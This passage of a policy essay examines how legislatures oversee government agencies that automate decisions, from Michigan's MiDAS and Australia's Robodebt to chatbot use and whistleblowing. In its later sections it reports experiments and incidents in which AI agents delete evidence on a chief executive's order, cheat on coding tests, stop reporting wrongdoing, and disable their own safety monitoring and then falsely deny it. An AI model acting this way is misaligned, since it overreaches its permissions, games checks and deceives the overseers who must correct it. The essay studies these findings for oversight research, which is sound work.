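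Better records of the model's scores would have helped show how nationality affected them, but would not have revealed Palmen's memo. An agency automated with AI still has managers and lawyers who write to each other about its mistakes, and a committee needs those messages as much as the logs.

### Systems inside official secrecy

Dutch officials had a legal duty to be open about childcare benefits, but military and intelligence agencies may lawfully keep much of what they do secret. When these agencies use AI, they create what Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not understand. The outer box is the secrecy that keeps most people from examining the system or learning that it exists.

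Secrecy and the opacity of AI systems each make the other harder to overcome. Secrecy keeps out the independent researchers, journalists and affected people who have found many of the faults in civilian systems. Even when members of Congress get access in a closed session, the officer they question may be able to tell them what the system recommended but not why.

In October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked President Trump for a closed-door briefing on his use of AI chatbots. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes their letter, which cited reports that in December 2025 Trump had spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

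Raskin and Garcia also cited two military cases as examples of AI misuse. One was a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children. In the other, the US military misidentified a ship and prepared to intercept it, which they said could have started a war with China. But they wrote only that Americans had a right to know "if" a chatbot's faulty advice had led to the children's deaths. They were still trying to learn what part AI had played.

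Most of their questions concerned records and access. They asked how long the White House keeps chatbot prompts and replies, what its contracts with suppliers contain, who can see the data and whether there had been earlier incidents. They argued that the Presidential Records Act covers chatbot conversations by the president and his staff. The National Archives advises federal agencies to keep AI results that officials rely on to make decisions, but it lets agencies judge when that applies.

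A human adviser who had spent hours with the president would at least remember the meeting, and a committee could try to question the adviser about it. If the president used a chatbot instead and nobody in the room saved the conversation, investigators would have to depend on those people's memories or on a copy held by the company that runs the chatbot. A saved conversation would give investigators a more exact record than any adviser could.

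As minority members, Raskin and Garcia could not subpoena either kind of record. A closed briefing would also lack the publicity that committee staff think makes hearings effective, since members who learned of a serious error from classified information could not freely tell the public about it.

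## Complaints, appeals, lawsuits and the press

Fire-alarm oversight relies on the people affected by an agency's decisions, such as claimants who lose a benefit, to find its mistakes. Those claimants can tell anyone, while members of Congress who hear of a mistake in a classified briefing may have to keep quiet about it. Yet two rule-based systems produced false accusations on a huge scale, even though the people accused had a right to appeal. MiDAS in Michigan did so for nearly two years, and Robodebt in Australia for more than four.

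### What has to happen before an alarm rings

A legislature can learn of a problem from complaints only if someone is harmed, notices the harm, works out which office caused it and complains. Whoever receives the complaint then has to connect it with others like it, because one refused claim looks like an ordinary mistake.

Suppose the invented benefits office decides 100,000 claims in six months and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Nobody outside the office investigates until ten people have complained about the same thing. When caseworkers decide the claims, they make 200 different kinds of mistake. One caseworker might misread the rules on self-employment, while another loses letters. Each kind of mistake affects five people. If 5 per cent of those affected complain, the office receives 50 complaints, but an average of only 0.25 about each kind of mistake, so nobody outside the office investigates.

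If one fault in a program causes all 1,000 errors, the 50 complaints are about the same thing and the alarm goes off. The office can lose this advantage if it doesn't tell people why they were refused. If only 0.5 per cent of them then complain, the fault produces five complaints, too few to set off the alarm.

Even if an AI agent gave everyone a reason, its explanations could hide a single fault. Suppose a badly worded line in its prompt causes the 1,000 errors, but the agent's separate letters to claimants seem to describe 40 different problems. The 50 complaints would then average 1.25 per apparent problem. Some claimants might also find the explanation so sensible that they never complain.

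Some people can't tell that anything has gone wrong. A Black taxpayer could not have learned from his own audit that the IRS was auditing Black taxpayers far more often than others. Other people benefit from a mistake and have no reason to complain. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) draws on an economic model by Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when it wrongly refuses them something but not when it wrongly grants it. If a program wrongly approved 1,000 claims, the recipients would not complain, so auditors have to look for that kind of error themselves.

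In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must tell welfare recipients why it plans to stop their payments and give them a hearing before it does so. Michigan's unemployment agency fell well short of that standard.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

The agency let MiDAS decide fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and some of the cases dated back to 2007. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, told Northern Express that a bill for almost $9,000 just arrived in the post. She later cleared her name.

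The first sign of the problem probably came from people who appealed, because they usually won. The state auditor reported in February 2016 that only 8 per cent of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But each successful appeal cleared only one person, and many people never appealed. The auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which left people unable to appeal in time. An error that a single system repeats thousands of times should be the easiest kind to detect, but most of the victims in Michigan did not speak up because the agency had not notified them properly.

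The legislature also had a warning that did not depend on complaints. In about 2015, its fiscal staff found that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, MIRS News Service reports. Legislators could have asked why fraud among unemployed people in Michigan had apparently risen so much. The money also gave the agency a reason not to look closely at its errors, although these figures don't prove that it ignored them for that reason.

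Reviewing the old findings took two years after the agency stopped relying on MiDAS alone:

| Cases reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by MiDAS without human backup (results by December 2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided with some human involvement (interim result, May 2017) | Part of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| All reviewed cases in which the person had not appealed (August 2017) | 62,784 | 70% |

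The agency's first review, conducted with the US Department of Labor, cleared people in 20,965 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). It left out more than half of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a Michigan member of Congress, then demanded a review of the rest, and the agency agreed. The fully automated decisions had ended 16 months earlier.

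The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the interim result for cases in which staff had played some part. Nearly half of the findings in these cases were wrong. That error rate was about half that of the fully automated cases, perhaps because staff caught mistakes or because they handled clearer cases.

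In August 2017, nearly four years after MiDAS began deciding cases alone, the agency announced that it had finished its review and would refund more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) counts 49,910 people in the reviewed cases and says the agency reversed 85 per cent of the accusations. But WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent of 62,784 cases.

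A lawsuit helped change how Michigan's unemployment agency treats people who dispute a finding. In a February 2017 agreement in the case, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) promised clearer forms and said it would continue to hold off collecting money while an appeal was pending. Both measures make it easier to complain. The agency later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which Bridge Michigan describes as designed to operate without human oversight.

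### Robodebt

In Australia, people complained about Robodebt and a tribunal agreed with them, but the government continued the program. An invented case shows the flaw in its calculation. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. In the other half she earns nothing, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. The program takes the tax office's figure for the year, A$13,000, and spreads it over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. It therefore counts A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits.

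The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare system, told people to explain such discrepancies and raised a debt if they did not. It looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, so people might have to find years-old payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

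The first warning came from inside the government, in legal advice in 2014 that income averaging would be unlawful. The first from outside came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can replace an agency's decision with its own. Its rulings began to question averaging in 2016, according to Bill Shorten's *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Shorten was a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible, so he had a political interest, but the Federal Court also found that there had been numerous such rulings. By the end of 2016 the scheme also faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's summary of the later inquiry. The government continued the scheme for nearly three more years.

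Ministers could learn from press coverage that people were angry, but the press could not settle whether averaging was lawful. The tribunal's rulings could have carried more weight, but the public could not read them. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, rejected the use of averaging. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the case public, The Canberra Times explains, but the department did not appeal and went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal was a verifier of the kind in Lupia and McCubbins's model, but its findings went mainly to the department, which had the most reason to ignore them.

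The department did not study the rulings either. The New Daily (2023) reported that the head of its appeals branch told the later inquiry she had not read a key decision, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year. The branch had other work, but nobody needed to read every decision in full to notice that the same objection to the same calculation kept recurring. Language models could now sort 13,000 rulings by legal issue quite cheaply, so an agency would find it harder to plead lack of time, though this would not make its officials want to know what the tribunal had found.

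In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. That month, lawyers filed a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Because the program had applied the same calculation to everyone, one lawsuit could challenge it for hundreds of thousands of people. Victims of 200 different caseworker mistakes would have had far more trouble suing together.

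The class action settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. A royal commission, an independent inquiry that can compel evidence, then uncovered more about what officials had known. The claimants used this evidence to allege that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. They appealed against the first settlement in September 2024, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

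The Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2026, almost 11 years after the scheme began. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the scheme had pursued. About 125,000 people had registered, and the total cost to the government had passed A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit, the new money comes to roughly A$3,500 per person if everyone who registered qualifies.

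### Whether agencies now listen

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several changes that would make problems with automated decisions easier to detect and challenge. It said departments that automate decisions should say so on their websites, explain the process in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. They should also let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The tribunal should publish first-tier social security rulings that raise important points of law, and departments should bring significant cases to the attention of senior officials. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

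Agencies have been slower to change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that accounted for almost 96 per cent of new tribunal cases. All four shared some lessons from tribunal cases, but most had no agency-wide way of using them to improve decisions. In many cases the agency sent documents but did not attend the hearing. Agencies learned especially little from cases they settled. A settlement can be a good result for the claimant, but it leaves no ruling for the next claimant to cite, and an agency could settle each complaint without fixing the fault that caused it.

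The ombudsman also describes a dispute that resembles the one in 2017. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated certain debts. In October the department announced that it would continue to follow its own interpretation of the law. A department may think a tribunal is wrong, and this time it stated its position publicly, so critics could at least respond. But the Federal Court said in 2021, in relation to Robodebt, that a government that disagrees with such rulings should appeal so that a court can settle the question.

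### The ChatGPT prompts in the humanities grants case

MiDAS and Robodebt used fixed rules, which lawyers could challenge once they had worked them out. When officials use a language model, the rule may be in a prompt, which can be very damaging evidence.

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship and cultural projects. PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) puts their value at more than $100 million. According to Government Executive, DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT to judge whether grants fell under diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in fewer than 120 characters, or about one short sentence each. A manager could have given human reviewers the same instruction aloud rather than in writing, and each might later have remembered it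 differently.

The scholars had difficulty getting this evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government had produced only 23 documents from the NEH to account for some 1,400 cancellations. In December 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and ordered the government to hand over material from DOGE and other agencies, including a shared spreadsheet that officials had used throughout the review. The government produced about 3,700 documents in January but withheld 96. In February she ordered it to release those too, and refused to let it keep some of the material confidential, including a text exchange from an NEH official's personal device.

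In May, McMahon ruled that the cancellations discriminated against viewpoints the administration disliked, violated equal protection and exceeded DOGE's authority. She also ruled that using ChatGPT did not excuse what officials had done, because the government had chosen to use it (Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, 2026). The government appealed in July.

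The first lawsuit came within weeks of the grant cancellations. The scholars knew that they had lost their grants and which agency had paid them, and their associations could find others in the same position and hire lawyers. A benefits claimant who lost her allowance because of a similar prompt would have none of these advantages. She might not even know that a language model had read her file, and a lawyer would have little reason to spend months fighting for documents over a single allowance.

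### Chat logs and freedom of information

A freedom of information request costs far less than a lawsuit, and journalists have begun to ask for officials' chatbot conversations. In Washington state, the reporter Nate Sanford obtained thousands of pages from local governments. They showed that officials had used ChatGPT to answer constituents' emails, write speeches and draft requests for public money. Many of the resulting documents lacked the label that state guidelines required. The disclosures led to further reporting on a city employee who had used AI in awarding a contract, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2026).

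Other places have been less open. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that the broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. In February 2026 Pennsylvania's records office largely sided with the governor, who argued that the chats were personal working papers and part of internal deliberation. *“Preliminary” by Policy?* explains that Kentucky's attorney general allowed the city of Louisville to withhold its employees' logs on similar grounds, comparing chatbot use to brainstorming. People have also begun to request such logs in California, and Choi (2026) wrote in April that the question might soon be tested there.

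*New Scientist* reports that one of its journalists asked for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and learned that many of the conversations counted as private. The Australian Department of Health (2026) lists a request for records of its secretary's AI use over almost three months.

In the Pennsylvania case, a rule meant to keep people in charge of AI helped keep its use secret. State policy allows employees to use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews, and the governor's office refused to release the chats on the grounds that they were "research and initial drafting." In the one log that WITF received, an employee had asked ChatGPT about changing land-use laws, and the governor's housing plan later contained similar ideas and language. The administration said the chat had not meaningfully influenced the plan. That may well be true,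 since the ideas are common among housing advocates, but outsiders cannot check it from a single conversation.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for an official's brainstorming with a chatbot than for a standing prompt that an AI agent applies to thousands of claims. Officials who expect to read their half-formed thoughts in a newspaper may stop asking awkward questions, or may put them to a chatbot on a private phone. A standing prompt is more like a staff manual than a private note, because it determines how the office treats the public. A legislature could protect employees' brainstorming while requiring agencies to release the standing instructions they give to AI systems, except for details that would help people commit fraud.

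When officials release chatbot logs, outsiders learn a good deal about how officials use the software. *GovChat* collected 3,216 conversations from 15 state and local governments through public records requests. About a fifth concerned policy analysis and 16 per cent contracting. The researchers found that 19 per cent of the legal citations the chatbots produced were wrong, and that officials sometimes left value judgments to the software. No comparable collection exists of officials' informal conversations with colleagues. But outsiders can't obtain chatbot conversations that an agency has deleted, and US federal agencies largely decide for themselves which AI outputs are important enough to keep.

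### When complainants use AI

Chatbots may also help people complain. A claimant can paste in a refusal letter and ask what it means, whether she can appeal, how long she has and what evidence she needs. In Michigan, where many people lost their chance to appeal because of poor notice, this help might have mattered more than a better appeals process, though it would have been less useful to people who never received a letter.

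Some appeals prepared with chatbots will be poor. According to research summarised by the attorneys general's association, chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, so they may encourage people to fight correct decisions. They also invent legal cases, and a database cited by the association has recorded more than 1,000 court cases worldwide since 2023 in which someone relied on such invented material. A claimant's conversations with a chatbot may also be used as evidence against her. In February 2026, one federal court held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not confidential legal communications, while another protected the ChatGPT logs of a woman who was suing without a lawyer.

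The greater danger for oversight is that complaints become so easy to make that nobody can read them all. Suppose chatbots raise the share of the benefits office's wronged claimants who complain from 0.5 to 5 per cent. The single software fault now produces 50 complaints. But the chatbots also help 600 people to complain whose claims the office had correctly refused. If an ombudsman has time to read only 100 of the 650 complaints, picked at random, about eight will concern the fault. That is still fewer than the ten needed to raise the alarm, even though ten times as many victims have complained.

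Cameron and Gordon describe a related problem among judges. If a judge dissents too often in the hope that a higher court will step in, that court may learn to ignore her. AI could lead officials to ignore complaints in the same way, even if nobody exaggerates, because a long, well-argued complaint no longer proves that its sender cared enough to spend a weekend on it. Legislators who once treated a thick pile of individual letters as a sign of real anger may need another way to gauge it.

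People in Pennsylvania have used AI to write appeals against refusals of public records. WPSU (2026) reports that the state's county commissioners' association wants new laws to deal with high-volume and bad-faith requests, including charges for especially burdensome ones. Supporters of open records answer that agencies too often refuse requests under broad and vague exemptions. Charges would reduce the number of requests, but they would also discourage poor people with good complaints.

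Sorting the complaints would do less harm. If the ombudsman used software to group all 650 by the decision that prompted them and the evidence in dispute, the 50 about one fault would stand out, and staff would need to read only a few to understand it. The ombudsman would have to do the grouping, or at least be able to check it, since an agency that sorted complaints about itself could scatter those 50 across a dozen categories. In Michigan and Australia, better sorting would not have helped the thousands of victims who never appealed. But if anyone outside the department had been allowed to search the 13,000 rulings, a sorting program could have found Carney's reasoning among them.

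## Staff who refuse orders or report wrongdoing

Staff see the instruction behind all of an office's refusal letters, not just the one letter a claimant receives, so they may recognise an unlawful policy before it harms anyone. They can refuse to carry it out, delay it, leak it to a journalist, or report it to an inspector general or a member of Congress.

US law bars federal agencies from punishing employees who refuse to break the law, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects employees who report lawbreaking or gross mismanagement. But an employee who gives classified documents to a newspaper can go to prison, and staff at intelligence agencies have weaker rights than most other federal employees.

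### What insiders have exposed

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that a great many scandals became known only because employees or officers spoke up. Its examples include the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance. It also cites Operation Fast and Furious, in which the federal firearms bureau let suspected traffickers buy guns, hoping to trace the weapons to Mexican drug cartels. An agent at the bureau told a senator about the operation, and a soldier at Abu Ghraib gave photographs of the abuse to army investigators.

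These examples show that insiders can expose serious abuses, but not how often they do, because an abuse that every insider kept quiet about can't be among them. Warnings also sometimes stay inside the agency, as happened with the early legal advice on Robodebt and Sandra Palmen's memo to the Dutch tax authority.

### Officials who obstruct elected leaders

A caseworker who is free to resist an unlawful order is also free to resist a lawful one. If the legislature makes the invented office's allowance more generous, caseworkers who think claimants are idle can keep demanding second medical letters. This is bureaucratic drift, even if the caseworkers say they are following their conscience. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order making it easier to dismiss staff in posts that influence policy, on the grounds that career employees had resisted and undermined their leaders' directives.

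Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that democracies want officials to carry out the legislature's decisions faithfully, like Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who executes an order as if he agreed with it. Democracies also want stewardship from officials, which means keeping the state stable and capable beyond the next election. Stewardship depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, so that some will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. Schmitz and Bryson accept that these aims conflict. A change that helps an agency apply new laws faster may also remove friction that would have restrained a reckless government.

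When officials formally refuse an order or report to an inspector general, they leave a record, and someone else can then decide whether they were right about the law. Quiet delay leaves an overseer little to examine, and it works as well against lawful orders as against unlawful ones.

### Whether AI will simply obey

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect AI to weaken both refusal and reporting. Human subordinates may refuse an unlawful order because the law protects them if they refuse, a later administration might prosecute them if they obey, or the order offends their consciences. By default, government AI would have none of these reasons to refuse, and developers would optimise it for obedience. It would not report wrongdoing either, because developers would have to build it to keep government secrets. Officials who understood this might give AI their most controversial work.

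Replacing staff with software also reduces the number of witnesses. If 40 caseworkers receive an unlawful instruction and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. If software that never reports anything replaces 37 of them, the chance falls to 14 per cent. The real fall might be smaller, because people in a large group often wait for somebody else to act.

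The prediction depends on how AI agents behave, and several experiments have put language models in situations where they could refuse orders or report wrongdoing. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, planned to tell the federal authorities, and was bleeding in the basement after going to meet the chief executive. The chief executive then asked the model to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

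Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models. In 105 of the 160 runs, the model deleted evidence. In 39 it refused but did nothing more, and in 16 it tried to get help. Seven models deleted evidence every time and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied in all ten runs, while its newer GPT-5.2 sought help in all ten. An agency's AI could therefore become more or less likely to report wrongdoing when the supplier replaces the model. The totals are a poor guide to how AI would behave in an ordinary benefits office today, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the instructions strongly pressed them to obey.

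Newer models also differ widely in how often they report wrongdoing. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put agents running the same model in teams of three and gave each agent a coding task with tests that no honest solution could fully pass. In a third of the 420 teams, a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did. The agents had no instructions to report on one another, yet about 30 per cent mentioned the teammate's cheating in their final reports. The rate was roughly 87 to 97 per cent for Anthropic's two Claude models, but between 0 and 20 per cent for most of the others.

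The agents often cheated too. About 63 per cent did so when the scripted teammate stayed silent, 66 per cent when it said it had cheated and 56 per cent when it said it had left the bad test unsolved. AI agents may therefore pick up bad habits from their teammates, as people in an office do.

### Refusing without reporting

An agent that refuses to do something wrong does not necessarily report it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, all of which received the same reward for the group's results. They tested ten versions of the model, saved at different points in training, running each version 30 times on each of three scenarios that were not part of the training. In one, the agents could take control from a human committee. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report on a product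 that could catch fire. In the third, agents faced pressure from other agents to join a cyberattack that would earn credit for a task they could not solve.

| Scenario | Refusal throughout training | Reporting in the earliest version tested | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | No agent took control | All runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | Fell to 36%, then recovered to 53% by the end |
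| Cyberattack | No agent joined in | 77% of runs | 0% of runs by the end |

The agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong, but in two of the scenarios they almost stopped telling humans. Zarov and colleagues suggest that this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though their experiments did not isolate the cause. If they are right, a supplier that trains agents only to complete an agency's work could unintentionally make them less likely to report wrongdoing.

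A silent refusal gives the legislature little help, because the head of the benefits office can give the job to a person or another model, and Congress may not find out unless somebody later reads the log. These results therefore support O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter more strongly on reporting than on refusal. They also suggest that obedience varies with how developers train a model and which model an agency buys.

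### False alarms

Agents that report too readily are also a problem. The three experiments don't test for this well, because the researchers built wrongdoing into the scenarios where they measured reporting. The closest evidence is a fishing game that Zarov and colleagues also ran. The agents asked for catches close to their sustainable quota, and none used the reporting authority. That is mildly reassuring, but the game is much simpler than an agency's legal duties.

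Even a low rate of false alarms would matter in an office that decides 200,000 claims a year. Suppose the office breaks the law in 100 of those decisions, and an AI agent correctly reports 90 of them but also wrongly reports 1 per cent of the lawful decisions. The inspector general would receive 2,089 reports, of which about one in 23 would be correct. A human whistleblower often risks a career, which gives investigators some reason to take the report seriously. An AI agent takes no such risk, so investigators would have to judge its reports on the evidence alone.

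Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose a procedure for screening such reports. A report would count as protected whistleblowing only if it came through an approved channel, alleged significant wrongdoing and did not contradict reliable evidence. It would normally go to internal compliance staff first, and reach an independent auditor or regulator only if the matter was urgent or the internal stage failed. They also ask whether European Union whistleblower protections cover engineers who build a system that reports wrongdoing.

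This procedure would catch many mistakes before they reached an outside investigator. But managers buried the Robodebt and Dutch warnings at this internal stage, so it matters a great deal who decides that the procedure has failed. Automatic reports to a congressional committee would bypass the agency's managers, but the committee would have to deal with the false alarms itself.

### AI that follows the law

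Refusing an unlawful order is less risky than reporting one, because the AI agent does not have to disclose any secrets. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents to refuse such orders in high-stakes settings such as government. The proposed agents would be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law, so they would also not use illegal means to carry out lawful orders. The article calls loyal agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

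Older proposals for law-abiding software relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code. Language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so the 2025 article proposes that agents obey a broad range of existing law, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It also proposes placing legal duties on the agents themselves, whereas current law places them on people and organisations.

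O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain why government needs such agents more than business does. Immunity rules protect officials from many lawsuits, governments often pay their damages, and a pardon can remove the threat of prosecution. Unlike software, human officials may still fear prison or an unpleasant congressional hearing. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than human officials.

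The main difficulty is deciding what the law requires when people disagree about it. When the new head of the invented benefits office tells an AI agent to read "too ill to work" as "unable to do any job whatever", the agent has to treat that reading as lawful or unlawful. If it defers to the government's lawyers, it will obey any order they say is lawful. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, needs reform to prevent biased opinions from being used to justify harmful uses of AI.

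The agent could instead predict how a court would rule. That standard would be more independent, but it would be unreliable for new statutes and for decisions that courts seldom review. It also would not always protect people, since an agent that followed the Dutch courts before 2019 would have demanded the same ruinous repayments of childcare benefit.

A developer could also build a method of legal interpretation into an agent. One question in the workshop report is whether an agent should be a textualist, following the words of a statute, or a purposivist, giving more weight to its aims. The choice could change the result in thousands of cases, and a legislature would have good reason to object if a private supplier made it. A law-following agent would also need a rule for cases where a department and a tribunal read the law differently, as in the 2024 Australian dispute over debt calculations.

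Developers would also have to decide how strictly an agent should obey. The workshop report notes that people often resent perfect enforcement of even the laws they support, and that automation could make rarely enforced rules harsher than legislators intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system.

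A narrower version of the proposal seems more workable. An agent could refuse plainly illegal orders, such as forging a record or destroying evidence under subpoena, and send disputed questions to a named official who must decide in writing. The written decision would let a court or committee see who chose the stricter reading of "too ill to work", though it would not settle what the phrase means. Such an agent should also have refused to delete the evidence in Rivasseau's scenario.

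### Agents that depart from instructions

AI agents may also depart from lawful instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing accounts of its models' misbehaviour under a new disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the first six cases included models that hid mistakes and broke rules.

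In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring in two incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitoring. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The incidents happened during internal coding work and were not among those the company considered most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

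AI agents add a kind of drift that can happen without anyone wanting it, unlike bureaucratic and coalitional drift. For example, an agent told to clear the benefits office's backlog might stop checking whether claimants had received notice, even though the legislature, the head of the office and the system's designer all wanted the check. Legislators can often guess how officials will drift by considering what those officials stand to gain. With an AI agent, they would have to rely much more on tests, which may miss the situation that causes the drift.

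Punishment is also less useful with AI agents. Schmitz and Bryson point out that accountability depends on people responding to penalties, such as losing a job. In terms of Lupia and McCubbins's model, an AI agent with nothing to lose faces an expected penalty of zero for lying, however often somebody checks. Developers can retrain an agent they catch lying, but somebody would still need to check whether the retraining worked.

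An agent's account of its work is therefore weak evidence. The benefits office should compare it with records that the agent cannot change, such as the postal service's list of notices sent. Human officials also mislead their superiors, and logs may make an AI agent easier to catch than a human official. But logs don't provide this advantage if the agent can switch them off. The agents in OpenAI's October disclosure had enough access to weaken the systems that monitored them.

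### When experienced staff leave

Somebody must be able to read those records and notice when a decision makes no sense. An experienced caseworker might know that one hospital always sends its letters late, or that a self-employed person's income figures can be misleading. Schmitz and Bryson argue that agencies using AI need enough staff to cope with crises and turnover without losing this kind of knowledge, and that people who work with AI must be able to verify that it is working correctly. They do not measure how quickly an agency loses expertise.

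The loss could be too gradual to notice. An office that loses 10 per cent of its experienced caseworkers each year and hires nobody will have fewer than half of them after seven years. If it does hire, recruits who only approve an AI agent's drafts may never learn to decide a difficult claim themselves. Good digital records would preserve some of what retiring caseworkers know, but they would be less useful for unwritten knowledge, such as which questions to ask about a suspicious file.

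This affects the other tools of oversight, because auditors need experienced reviewers to decide sample claims again, and committees need witnesses who understand how the office worked before automation. Schmitz and Bryson also warn that a supplier could go bankrupt, abandon its product or exploit a government's dependence on it. If a committee discovered a serious fault in the benefits office's AI agent, it might have to let the agent keep deciding claims because the office no longer had enough people who could do the work.

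## Who answers for an automated decision, and how it is put right

A committee that finds a serious fault in the benefits office's AI agent will want the fault corrected and someone to answer for it. An office staffed by people can achieve both by dismissing a caseworker who ignored the law, because that person makes no more unlawful decisions and the remaining caseworkers have a reason to be careful. Withdrawing a faulty version of the agent also stops the unlawful decisions, but it has no deterrent effect on the next version.

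### Which sanctions still work

The main sanctions against an agency staffed by people are dismissals, budget cuts, damages and new laws. The threat of dismissal can still deter managers and designers at an automated agency, but such an agency has fewer staff, and each of them affects far more decisions.

A budget cut is more likely to backfire, because it gives the agency a reason to replace more of its staff with software. The agency can also easily cut the people who check that software, since the system keeps deciding claims without them. Damages compensate victims, but the money usually comes from taxpayers, as it did after Robodebt.

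A new law may be easier to carry out with software than with staff. If Congress tells the benefits office to accept medical letters up to 180 days old, a programmer can change the limit in a rule-based system in minutes, while managers in a human office would have to retrain everybody. An office that uses an AI agent would have to change the agent's instructions and then test whether the change has the intended effect.

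Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents. Since an AI agent has nothing to lose, a penalty helps only if it falls on someone who can fix the cause of the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists biased training data, model errors and badly defined objectives as possible causes.

### Finding the right person

Suppose a supplier updates the model behind the benefits office's agent, and the agent starts giving less weight to letters from small clinics. Over three months it refuses 900 people who qualify. A reviewer approves each refusal after five minutes with the file.

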